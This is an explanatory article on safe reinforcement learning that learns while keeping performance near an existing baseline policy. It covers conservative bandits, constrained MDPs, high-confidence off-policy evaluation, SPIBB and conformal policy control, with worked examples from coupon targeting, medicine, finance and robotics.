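# Safe reinforcement learning with baseline-performance constraints in digital marketing, healthcare, finance and robotics

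## Why a system that learns in use needs a baseline

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by taking actions and observing the results. It suits problems where each decision changes the circumstances of the next, such as adjusting a patient's dose over several weeks, steering a robot or bidding for advertising space through the day. Many of its early successes came in games and simulators, where a mistake wastes only computing time. In live use, mistakes can harm customers and patients, lose people's savings or damage machines. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that addresses this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines its goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment".

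An organisation considering such a system usually already has a way of making decisions, such as a coupon rule, a treatment protocol, a trading rule or a hand-tuned controller. Researchers call this the baseline policy. It is acceptable, though perhaps not the best available. Much of the work on safe learning allows the system to search for a better policy, provided that it does not perform much worse than the baseline while learning.

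### A shop that chooses discounts

*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes work with a large American home-decor retailer that emails more than 20 million customers one coupon each per day. The retailer has to choose whether each coupon offers 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 per cent off.

The state is what the shop knows about a customer when it chooses a coupon: past purchases, recent website visits and the coupons of the last few weeks. The action is the coupon. The reward is the revenue after the discount, so an order of 100 dollars with a 20 per cent coupon yields 80. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is, given the present state and action. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions.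 An episode is one complete run of decisions, here perhaps a month of coupons to one customer.

The state matters because customers remember. For 11 days the retailer sent random coupons to 150,000 customers, and Baek and colleagues looked at who bought. Among customers offered a small discount (12 or 15 per cent), the purchase rate was 70 per cent higher if their best coupon of the previous five days had also been small than if it had been 17 or 20 per cent. A generous coupon today can therefore weaken tomorrow's. In a simplified model of a customer who remembers the best offer of the last three days, the best policy can be a weekly cycle: 15 per cent for three days, 12 per cent for three days, then 20 per cent once. A rule that looks only at the next day's revenue has no reason to plan such a cycle. (The system that the retailer deployed does look only one day ahead, though it takes past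 coupons into account, so it is simpler than full reinforcement learning.)

Nobody tells the shop in advance how customers will respond. It has to explore, that is, to take some actions partly to learn what they do. Nishimura, Kobayashi and Nakata (2024), in *Balancing Immediate Revenue and Future Off-Policy Evaluation in Coupon Allocation*, describe the trade-off: sending the coupon that currently looks best earns more now, while sending others yields the data for a better policy later. The usual measure of what exploration costs is regret, the reward lost while learning, compared with always following the best policy. In the simplest setting, where no state carries over from one decision to the next (a "multi-armed bandit"), regret after $n$ decisions is

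$$R(n) = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{a_t}$$

where $\mu^*$ is the expected reward of the best action and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the action taken at step $t$. A system that learns keeps $R(n)$ growing more slowly than $n$, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

Regret does not measure when losses occur, and most of them occur early. To control them, an algorithm needs a cautious estimate of each action's average reward. One such estimate is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average exceeds with a stated probability. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) computes it as the average reward observed so far minus a margin, $\hat\mu - \sqrt{\psi/T}$, where $T$ is the number of times the system has tried the action and $\psi$ grows only slowly with $T$. Four times as many trials roughly halve the margin. Narrowing it enough to be useful can take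 a while in a shop where purchases are rare. In the retailer's random group, over 99.9 per cent of customer-days ended without one. For an untried action the margin has no limit, so the bound is set to the lowest value the model permits, which is zero.

### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

Suppose the shop's owner demands that, from the first day on, total expected revenue to date never fall more than 10 per cent below what the present coupon rule would have earned. To certify an action in advance, an algorithm must show that the action meets this demand in every environment consistent with the available information. Before the first trial, that includes environments in which an untried coupon sells nothing. The algorithm therefore cannot certify any untried coupon, and the shop cannot gather the missing evidence without sending one. A better algorithm would not supply that evidence,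 so the shop needs knowledge from outside the trial to rule out such environments.

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, set out the same point in one of the simplest problems of control theory. One of their examples is keeping a room within a safe range of temperatures. If $x_t$ is the room's distance from the target temperature and $u_t$ the setting of the heater, then

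$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance and the controller does not know $a$ or $b$. Take a room that has already drifted from the target. Whatever setting the controller picks, there are values of $a$ and $b$ for which the next temperature lies outside the range. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that $a$ and $b$ lie within known limits, and that there is a known controller which keeps the room safe at the beginning. Apart from terms that vanish in long runs, they note, the second assumption amounts to being able to identify any safe controller at all.

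*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how knowing a safe policy in advance strengthens the safety guarantee. The algorithm starts from a policy whose expected harm is strictly below the permitted limit. It runs that policy until the data are good enough, then chooses only among policies whose harm stays under the limit on a pessimistic estimate. With high probability, no policy it runs exceeds the limit. When Liu and colleagues assume only that such a policy exists, without knowing which one it is, they prove the weaker guarantee that total violation stays below a fixed amount however long learning lasts, though it need not be zero. Their bound on regret grows as the known policy's harm approaches the limit, so a baseline that only just complies leaves little room to learn.

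García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same view through practical control tasks. A system that explores at random has to enter a dangerous state before it can label it dangerous. Their method starts with a safe baseline and makes small random changes to its actions. In their helicopter task, the helicopter never crashes without these changes, but the system also discovers nothing.

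The prior knowledge need not take the form of a baseline. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) can derive a cautious starting policy from a simulator if engineers can bound the simulator's error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) use an automatic instructor that steps in before the learner breaks a constraint. The instructor need not know how to do the task, but someone still has to supply the interventions. A baseline is useful mainly because one often already exists. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) name digital marketing, healthcare, finance and robotics as fields that need guarantees during learning, and observe that a satisfactory existing policy is common. However, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021),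 a survey, cautions that prior knowledge is often specific to one task and sometimes absent.

A baseline with a known value also lets a system experiment. Suppose a shop's present coupon rule earns 1,000 dollars a day. After nine days the shop has 9,000 dollars, exactly 90 per cent of what the rule would earn in ten. On the tenth day it can send everybody an untried coupon and still meet the owner's demand even if nobody buys. The accumulated revenue makes the trial permissible, although the shop has learned nothing new about that coupon.

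Companies already do something similar when they run an A/B test, which shows a new version to a random share of customers and the old version to the rest. If 10 per cent of customers see the new version and revenue cannot be negative, the company can lose at most the revenue those customers would have brought in, because the other 90 per cent still get the baseline. Wu and colleagues add that such a test can take too long when the two versions differ only slightly.

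### What "known" and "reliable" assume

Calling a baseline known and reliable involves three assumptions. One is that the system can run it at any time. The retailer can do this because the old coupon rule is still on the server, but the rule may not work as it did before. Garcelon and colleagues point out that trials can lead the system into a state that the baseline would never have reached, and that returning to the baseline from there may not restore its usual reward. After a week of 20 per cent coupons, for example, the old rule's 12 per cent coupon might sell less than its records suggest. In medicine or robotics, the old policy may be unable to recover from some states at all.

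Its value must also be known, or at least open to estimation. Wu and colleagues consider this reasonable for an action that a company has used for a long time, and they show that an algorithm can estimate an unknown value as it goes without losing much. Old records do go out of date when prices, seasons or customers change. The home-decor retailer avoided the problem by leaving half of its customers on the old algorithm during the test, which measured the baseline under the same conditions as its rival. (The new algorithm earned 4.5 per cent more revenue.)

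Finally, the baseline's value must be acceptable. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, assume that the baseline always achieves some minimum performance, on the grounds that it is the strategy in current use. This is the least justified of the three assumptions, because an organisation can use a rule for years for its good average result without knowing what the rule does to a minority of the people concerned. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, drop the assumption. Their algorithm stays close to the baseline at first and moves further away when harm rises or reward falls. On five control tasks, it averaged 40 per cent more reward than competing methods, with a tenth of the violations. A flawed baseline can evidently still guide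 learning, but it cannot serve as the safe first action.

### Limits on lost reward and limits on harm

A baseline can earn well and still do harm, so two kinds of limit need separate names. A performance constraint limits how far reward may fall below the baseline policy's. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional company, Zonlex, that cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point while it experiments with its website. In symbols, with $\mu_b$ the baseline's expected reward per decision,

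$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_{a_i} \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_b \quad \text{for every } t$$

and Zonlex has $\alpha = 0.1$. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats $\alpha$ as the manager's appetite for risk: a small value permits only small losses and slows exploration.

A safety constraint limits a harm measured separately from reward, such as collisions or low blood sugar, usually by setting a ceiling $d$ on a policy's expected total harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, argues against relying instead on penalties subtracted from the reward, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even in training, and may not fit a smooth numerical penalty. For example, a drone could transmit more data by flying close to obstacles, and under a penalty, enough extra data would outweigh the risk of a crash. A separate constraint prevents the extra data from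 offsetting that risk. However, a safety constraint alone is not enough, because a robot can satisfy it by standing still and not doing its task.

The same mathematical form that caps harm also caps quantities not usually associated with safety, such as spending. *Next Best Action* (2026), a study of coupon targeting, maximises the long-term value of customers while capping coupon spending.

Methods also differ in whether they guarantee that every policy used during learning will meet the constraint, or only the final one. A guarantee on the final policy may be enough if all the learning happens in an accurate simulator, but it doesn't protect real patients or machines during learning. In the experiments of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard method that adjusts the weight on the constraint as it learns broke the constraint significantly during training, while two competing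 methods remained safe. In several earlier algorithms that Liu and colleagues review, the total violation can grow with the square root of the number of episodes. At that rate, going from 100 to 10,000 episodes multiplies the total violation by ten while the average per episode falls to a tenth, so an engineer who looks only at the average would see steady improvement.

The protection needed during learning depends on how much harm one trial can do. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives healthcare and investment as examples of tasks where losses beyond the baseline's are unacceptable. The table lists typical cases.

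| Sector | Typical baseline | Typical constraint | Cost of one bad trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital marketing | The coupon or recommendation rule now in production | Revenue no more than a set share below the current rule's; a cap on discounts | A lost sale, or a discount for someone who would have bought anyway |
| Healthcare | The current treatment protocol, or clinicians' usual decisions | A limit on dangerous events, such as low blood sugar | Injury to a patient, possibly permanent |
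| Finance | The present portfolio or trading rule | A limit on losses, on average or in the worst cases | Lost capital and, at the extreme, bankruptcy |
| Robotics | A tested controller, often tuned by hand | No collisions; positions within a safe region | A damaged machine or an injured bystander |

A guarantee that suits a retailer, which can spread its bad trials over millions of emails, may be useless to a hospital, which cannot offset an injury to one patient with better results for others. Researchers have developed five kinds of guarantee for learning systems. Safe policy improvement uses past data to prove before deployment that, with high probability, a new policy is no worse than the baseline by more than a stated margin. Conservative exploration lets a system learn in live use while keeping its total reward near the baseline's. A stricter form applies this limit to every episode,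 so that gains in one cannot make up for losses in another. Constrained Markov decision processes cap expected harm separately from reward. Backup controllers override a proposed action when it could lead to an unsafe state.

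## Proving a new policy better from past data

An organisation that has run a baseline policy for some time usually has records of the situations that arose, the actions the policy took, and the outcomes. Safe policy improvement uses those records to test a new policy, so the organisation can decide whether to deploy it without first trying it on customers or patients.

The records show only what happened under the old policy. A retailer whose rule mostly sends 12 per cent coupons has little data on other coupons. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records, has to extrapolate when it estimates the value of actions that rarely appear in them. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) points out that errors in these estimates can spread. The algorithm calculates the value of each state partly from its estimates for the states that follow, so one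 bad estimate affects many others. The search for a better policy makes this worse because it tends to pick actions whose value the algorithm overestimates.

### Weighting the old episodes

Off-policy evaluation uses data that one policy produced to estimate how a new policy would perform. The standard technique is importance weighting. For a single decision, the weight is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy sends a 20 per cent coupon by email to a random tenth of customers, and the new policy would send it to half. The new policy would have sent five times as many of these emails, so an analyst counts each recorded coupon email five times.

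An episode needs one such ratio for each step. Write $\tau$ for an episode with states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ over $T$ steps. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Pr(\tau\mid\pi) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $p$ gives the probability of the starting state and $P$ the transition probabilities. Now divide the probability under the new policy $\pi_e$ by the probability under the old policy $\pi_b$. The terms $p$ and $P$ appear in both and cancel, which leaves

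$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The analyst does not need to know how customers respond to coupons, only how likely each policy was to choose each action. If $R(\tau)$ is the episode's total reward, the weighted rewards of the old episodes have the right average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(\tau)R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_e)\,R(\tau)$$

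The last expression is the new policy's expected reward. The derivation assumes that future customers will behave like past ones and that the recorded state includes everything that influenced the past choices. Medical records often leave out some of those influences.

Importance sampling works poorly in practice when episodes are long. Suppose the old policy tosses a coin each day to choose between two coupons, and the new policy always sends the smaller one. An episode's weight doubles each day the old policy sent the smaller coupon, and drops to zero if it ever sent the larger one. After ten days, about one episode in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout and has a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, while the rest have a weight of zero. About ten of 10,000 recorded episodes would therefore determine the whole estimate. With 20-day episodes, a match would have a weight of more than a million,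 and the records would probably contain none.

The estimate is still right on average, but a company that relies on it needs to know how far off it may be. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) examined this problem on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They recorded 100,000 episodes of 20 steps and scaled each episode's reward to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A common formula for the lower confidence bound subtracts a margin that grows with the largest possible value, so it gave a bound of −5,831,000 even though the quantity being estimated cannot be negative.

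The remedy is to cap each weighted reward at a threshold, which worked best at around 100 in this case. Reducing large values can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With the cap, the bound was 0.154. The estimate is also too low on average when the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, because episodes with those actions are missing from the records and no reward is negative. The missing episodes can therefore make a good policy fail the test, but they cannot make a bad one pass.

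Even with the cap, the method needs a lot of data. In the same paper, Thomas and colleagues built a simulator from the records of a large company's website. The simulator describes each visitor with 31 numbers, and a policy chooses between two classes of advertisement 20 times per episode. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086, about 12 per cent more. The 95 per cent lower bound for the new policy rose above the old policy's value only after two million episodes, when it reached 0.077. With five million it was 0.0803. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can hope to collect that many episodes, but few hospitals could.

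### One candidate and one test

Evaluation presupposes a candidate policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe a procedure that also searches for one. The user sets a performance floor $\rho_-$ and an error rate $\delta$. The algorithm then returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", and it guarantees that

$$\Pr(\text{the algorithm returns a policy with performance below } \rho_-) \le \delta$$

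If a company sets the floor at its current policy's estimated performance and $\delta$ at 0.05, its risk of adopting a policy that performs below that floor is at most 5%.

Searching and testing on the same data would break this guarantee. If an analyst tests two bad policies, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and accepts any that passes, the chance of a mistake can reach 10 per cent. A real search compares far more than two policies. Thomas and colleagues therefore use only a fifth of the episodes for the search and keep the rest to test one candidate once. If the candidate's lower confidence bound on the test data reaches the floor, the algorithm returns that policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the company keeps its baseline. This result may mean that no better policy exists, or only that there are too few records to prove one better.

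The search uses its small sample to predict the bound that each policy would obtain on the larger sample. Among the policies likely to pass the test, it picks the one with the best estimated performance. With few episodes, the chosen policy tends to overfit the small sample and fail the test. To guard against this, the algorithm can consider only mixtures of a new policy with the initial one. In an equal mixture, an action that has probability 0.4 under the initial policy must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. On Mountain Car, this restriction reduced the number of episodes needed for a strictly guaranteed improvement from 900 to 400.

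The test can use any of three lower bounds, which differ in what they assume:

- The concentration inequality is the capped bound described above. It needs only independent, non-negative values, whatever their distribution, and in return its margins are wide.
- Student's t-test treats the average of the weighted rewards as normally distributed. This becomes reasonable with very many episodes, but a few huge weights can delay that point for a long time.
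- The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded values, with repetition, and derives the bound from the spread of their averages. It assumes that the recorded values are representative of all possible ones.

Thomas and colleagues compared the concentration inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap on artificial data with a similarly long tail of large values, allowing each a 5 per cent error rate. The concentration inequality never erred in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent with small samples and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 per cent at every sample size from 20 to 2,000. Only the concentration inequality supports the guarantee exactly as stated, and the paper calls the other versions "semi-safe". A company that chooses the bootstrap needs less data but accepts that the true error rate may exceed $\delta$.

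The marketing experiment in this paper used data from a Fortune 20 company and almost the same set-up as the website simulator. Thomas and colleagues set the floor at the initial policy's estimated performance and $\delta$ at 0.05. They ran the procedure in rounds, adding between 50 and 500 episodes per round, and tested every bound with and without the restriction on the search. They repeated each version ten times and measured performance over 20,000 simulated episodes. The bootstrap needed the least data and the concentration inequality the most. The procedure did not accept a policy below the floor in any trial.

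That result is encouraging, but ten trials provide little evidence about a 5 per cent error rate. A version with that error rate would still have about a 60 per cent chance of making no errors in ten trials. The visitors were also simulated, and real ones may respond differently.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

High Confidence Policy Improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so one doubtful choice can cause it to reject a candidate that is better everywhere else. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which works state by state. If an action's count in the records for a given state is below a threshold $N$, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least $N$ times.

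Suppose a shop has records of 1,000 emails to customers in the same state and sets $N$ at 100.

| Coupon | Baseline's share of emails | Emails recorded | Average revenue recorded | Share if the highest estimate wins | Share under SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 60% | 600 | $1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 35% | 350 | $1.20 | 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 50 | $2.00 | 100% | 5% |

The 20 per cent coupon has the highest estimated average, but the estimate comes from only 50 emails, so one or two large orders could account for it. If the coupon's true average is 80 cents and the other two averages are accurate, the baseline earns $1.06 per email. A policy that follows the highest estimate earns 80 cents, about a quarter less, while SPIBB earns $1.18. SPIBB's 12-cent advantage over the baseline does not depend on the 20 per cent coupon's true average, because both policies send that coupon to the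 same 5 per cent of customers. The drawback is that SPIBB would still send it to only 5 per cent if it really did earn two dollars.

For longer episodes, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the same counts and repeats the step until the policy stops changing. The guarantee takes the form

$$\Pr\left(V_{\text{new}} \ge V_{\text{baseline}} - \zeta\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $V$ is a policy's expected total reward and $\zeta$ the permitted loss. A higher threshold reduces the permitted loss but leaves fewer actions that the policy may change.

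*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) compares this rule with a looser one, which lets the new policy drop a rarely recorded action that looks bad but not use such an action more often than the baseline does. The looser rule does better in experiments, but the safety proof covers only the strict one. The paper's method replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual limit. With the threshold at ten, it improved on SPIBB in average performance and safety.

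These thresholds are far below what the theory requires. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, note that researchers usually choose $N$ by hand and then calculate the loss it permits. That loss can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the permitted loss was about 41 points with $N$ at 200 and still about 19 with $N$ at 1,000. If each round is worth one point either way, the gap between winning every round and losing every round is only 40 points. In the experiments, SPIBB did much better than these limits, so the case for using it rests more on its observed behaviour than on the guarantee.

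### Fewer data and larger problems

Using what engineers already know about a system can reduce the number of records needed. For example, a robot's motor may fail with the same probability in many different positions, even if that probability is unknown. Engelen and colleagues pool the records of all state-action pairs that share such a probability, so each pair reaches the threshold sooner. Before looking at any data, they also remove actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what the system can guarantee from the same state, because no optimal policy would use them.

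Each of these two techniques made SPIBB up to about a hundred times more data-efficient on some of the five test problems and had no effect on others. With pooling, however, a misleading sample distorts every pair that shares it, and in three of the five problems the worst of the 1,024 runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect and kept most of the gain in data efficiency.

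Counting fails altogether when states rarely repeat, as with camera images or detailed customer profiles. Systems for such problems often learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and reward. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) explains how such a model can mislead a search for better policies. Training makes the model accurate on average over the recorded data, so a large error in a region that the baseline rarely visited barely affects the training score. In the paper's example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in such a region, where every real reward is negative, so a policy that is optimal in the model goes straight there.

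One method limits how much each update may change the probability of any action. The model's error provably stays bounded if no probability grows by a factor of more than $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, each update can raise an action's probability by only about 1 per cent. The practical algorithm discourages larger changes without forbidding them. On 57 Atari games, it matched or exceeded two established methods.

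On Atari, the algorithm collected fresh data with each new policy, so the result does not show that the approach would work on fixed records. Delgrange and colleagues also tried a variant that improved its policy on episodes generated by the world model, which is closer to learning from records. The variant made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the established methods.

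### How far to depart from a safe policy

Disagreement between good policies, like low counts, is a sign that the data cannot show which choice is better, and it can be used even if no two people have the same record. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider a single decision about each person, whether to treat. Their algorithm uses part of the data to find the policy that appears best and all others that do nearly as well. Where these policies disagree about a person, it may abstain and let the baseline decide. The algorithm then tests the combined policy against the baseline on separate data. It tries several levels of willingness to abstain and makes the test stricter to account for the extra attempts.

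In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, this method kept its error rate within the permitted 5 per cent. With about 1,000 samples or more, it found improvements more often than two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement did, and the improvements were larger. With 500 samples or fewer, a simpler method that picks the policy with the best estimate and tests it once did better. The comparison involved only single yes-or-no decisions, so it did not test how the method handles the enormous weights that long episodes produce.

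Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, treat the distance from the baseline as the quantity to set. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$ that some other method has optimised without regard to safety. The policy that they deploy is

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the situation and $\beta$ a cap. If the safe policy sends the 20 per cent coupon to 5 per cent of customers and the optimised policy to 40 per cent, a cap of 2 reduces the 40 to 10, before the algorithm rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A very small cap reproduces the safe policy and a very large one the optimised policy.

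The user sets a limit on average harm, measured for example as the share of actions that break a rule. Starting with the smallest cap, the algorithm estimates the harm at each setting by weighting the safe policy's records. It adds an allowance for the next case, assuming the worst possible outcome, and chooses the last cap before the total exceeds the limit. This is a form of conformal calibration, a family of methods that use past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate for the next one. The expected harm is then at most the user's limit plus a term that is small if no single record has much influence on the chosen cap.

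In one experiment a language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design, where many sequences are impossible to make. Without the cap, impossible sequences soon made up more than 80 per cent of its proposals. With the cap, their share stayed near the chosen limit. Moderate limits even led to slightly better designs, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. Those limits, however, allowed more than 60 per cent of proposals to fail, which is harmless in a simulated laboratory and unthinkable in a clinic. Prinster and colleagues add that the guarantee is an average over all cases and does not show that an action is safe for a particular patient. It also lapses if the mix of cases changes. (Where engineers know which states are unsafe, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, block actions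 that could lead there while the policy improves.)

### Actions the baseline rarely takes

The main objection to proof from past data is that a baseline which rarely varies its actions provides little evidence about alternatives. For example, a coupon rule might always send 12 per cent to customers of a certain kind. Importance weighting then counts no reward for any other coupon, since no recorded episode contains one. SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability of zero for other coupons, and conformal policy control caps their probability at a multiple of the baseline's, which is also zero. These methods would not approve a bad policy here, but they could not find a better one either.

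Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the old policy sometimes took the actions the new one would take. Sawarni and colleagues require that every kind of person had at least a known minimum chance of receiving either treatment. Delgrange and colleagues, like Prinster and colleagues, require the old and new policies to allow the same actions. A company can meet these requirements by adding some randomness to its baseline in advance, as the home-decor retailer did with its random coupons, but a hospital that follows a fixed protocol usually cannot.

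When an action is rare in the past records but not absent, the organisation can improve its policy in rounds. In each round it proves a modest improvement, deploys the improved policy, and uses the new records to prove the next improvement. If each round can at most double an action's probability, a coupon offered 5 per cent of the time can reach 80 per cent in four rounds, and each round yields more evidence about the coupon than the last.

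Thomas and colleagues tested this idea on Mountain Car. Their method, with the t-test or the bootstrap, reached a performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when all 200 episodes came from the initial policy. It reached between 0.7 and 0.86 when they spread the episodes over successive policies. Better policies visit the situations that matter for still better ones, so the bounds there become tighter.

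The number of rounds need not be large. According to *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020), a widely used algorithm changes the policy in use half a million to a million times while learning standard simulated control tasks. The paper's method learned such tasks with five to ten deployments, few enough that an organisation could review each policy by hand. The experiments show that a few deployments can supply enough data, but because learning began from scratch, they do not show whether every policy along the way would match a good baseline.

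Each round also carries its own risk of accepting a bad policy. If that risk is 5 per cent, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in ten rounds could be as high as 50 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the organisation can allow only a 0.5 per cent risk per round, which requires more data each time.

Alternation does not help with an action that the baseline never takes, because the action's probability starts at zero and doubling it leaves it at zero. Someone has to try that action first, and the organisation must decide how much reward it can accept losing on the attempt.

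## Exploring while total reward stays near the baseline

Conservative exploration sets in advance the fraction $\alpha$ of the baseline's reward that the system may lose while learning. The system learns in live use, on real customers, and its total expected reward to date must never fall below $1-\alpha$ times what the baseline would have earned. It can try a new action without prior proof that the action is good, provided the total would stay above this limit even if the action turned out badly.

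Wu and colleagues worked out this idea for bandits, where the absence of states makes it easiest to follow.

### Paying for trials with past reward

The conservative budget is the reward that the system has accumulated above the required minimum. With $\mu_b$ for the baseline's expected reward per decision and $\mu_{a_i}$ for that of the action taken at decision $i$, the budget after $t$ decisions is

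$$Z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_{a_i} - (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_b$$

The performance constraint holds as long as $Z_t$ never becomes negative.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per decision and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The required minimum then rises by 0.45 with every decision, so the budget grows by 0.05 each time the system plays the baseline. An untried action might earn nothing, so trying it once could reduce the budget by 0.45, the amount that nine baseline decisions add. If the system tries the action on its tenth decision, its expected total is at least 4.5, exactly 90 per cent of the baseline's 5.

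Trials risk less reward as evidence accumulates. If the action's lower confidence bound rises to 0.35, another trial risks only 0.10, which two baseline decisions would offset. At 0.45, another trial risks nothing, and the system can take the action any number of times.

The obvious way to use such a budget is to build it up before exploring, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. The system plays the baseline until the budget covers the most that a standard bandit algorithm could lose over the whole planning period (five years, for Zonlex), then runs that algorithm without restriction. A longer planning period requires more time on the baseline, during which the system learns nothing about the alternatives. In the worst case, this multiplies regret by a factor of the order of $1/(\alpha\mu_b)$, which is 20 in the example.

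The better algorithm, Conservative UCB, plays the baseline only when the reward constraint requires it. Ordinary UCB (upper confidence bound) always takes the action whose average reward could plausibly be the highest. The conservative version first estimates the budget that would remain after taking that action. It values every past trial at the current lower confidence bound of the action tried, adds the proposed action's lower bound, and subtracts the required minimum total reward. If the result is not negative, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline. Because the algorithm revalues all past trials each time, new evidence that an action is good also raises the value of that action's earlier trials, and the budget estimate can jump.

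With a probability that the user sets, the constraint then holds after every decision. The regret after $n$ decisions with $K$ alternatives is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_b}$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is what ordinary UCB loses anyway. The second is the price of the constraint, and the algorithm adds it once instead of multiplying the whole loss. In a simulation with a baseline worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

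A shop with hundreds of possible emails cannot test each one separately at length. The algorithm in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* assumes that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the size of the discount and the time of day, so the results of one email help predict those of others that share its features. The algorithm keeps the set of all weights consistent with the data. Records of the baseline alone may leave that set large, even if they determine the baseline's own value precisely. The algorithm identifies the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, and takes it only if the constraint would hold under the least favourable ones. Otherwise it uses the baseline, which happens at most a fixed number of times, however long the algorithm runs. In a simulation with 100 actions and the tenth best as the baseline, it never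 broke the constraint. The unconstrained version broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

### Four ways to define "near the baseline"

Playing the baseline always adds to the budget in a bandit, but it may not when actions affect future states, because exploration can lead to states where the baseline earns less. If a run of generous coupons cuts the baseline's earnings from 0.5 to 0.4 per decision, the required minimum still rises by 0.45 each time, so playing the baseline shrinks the budget by 0.05 per decision. An action that looks safe from its immediate reward can also lead to a state from which no policy can catch up with the required minimum.

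The comparison with the baseline is harder to define because the system and the baseline would by now be in different states. Garcelon and colleagues extended conservative exploration from bandits to MDPs and considered four definitions.

One version of the constraint compares long-run averages. Every policy has a gain, the average reward per step it would earn if run forever, and the constraint could require the gains of the policies played so far to add up to at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total. But a learning system changes policies often. A policy that withholds discounts may lose sales for a month before customers adjust, then earn well from then on. If the system replaces it after three weeks, the shop has lost sales and never received the later earnings, yet the policy's high gain still counts toward meeting the constraint.

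Garcelon and colleagues reject comparing the money actually earned, which a manager might prefer, because chance affects both the algorithm's earnings and the baseline's. Even the best policy can fall behind the baseline through an unlucky run of customers, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to keep up. Allowing for luck would require loosening the limit by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

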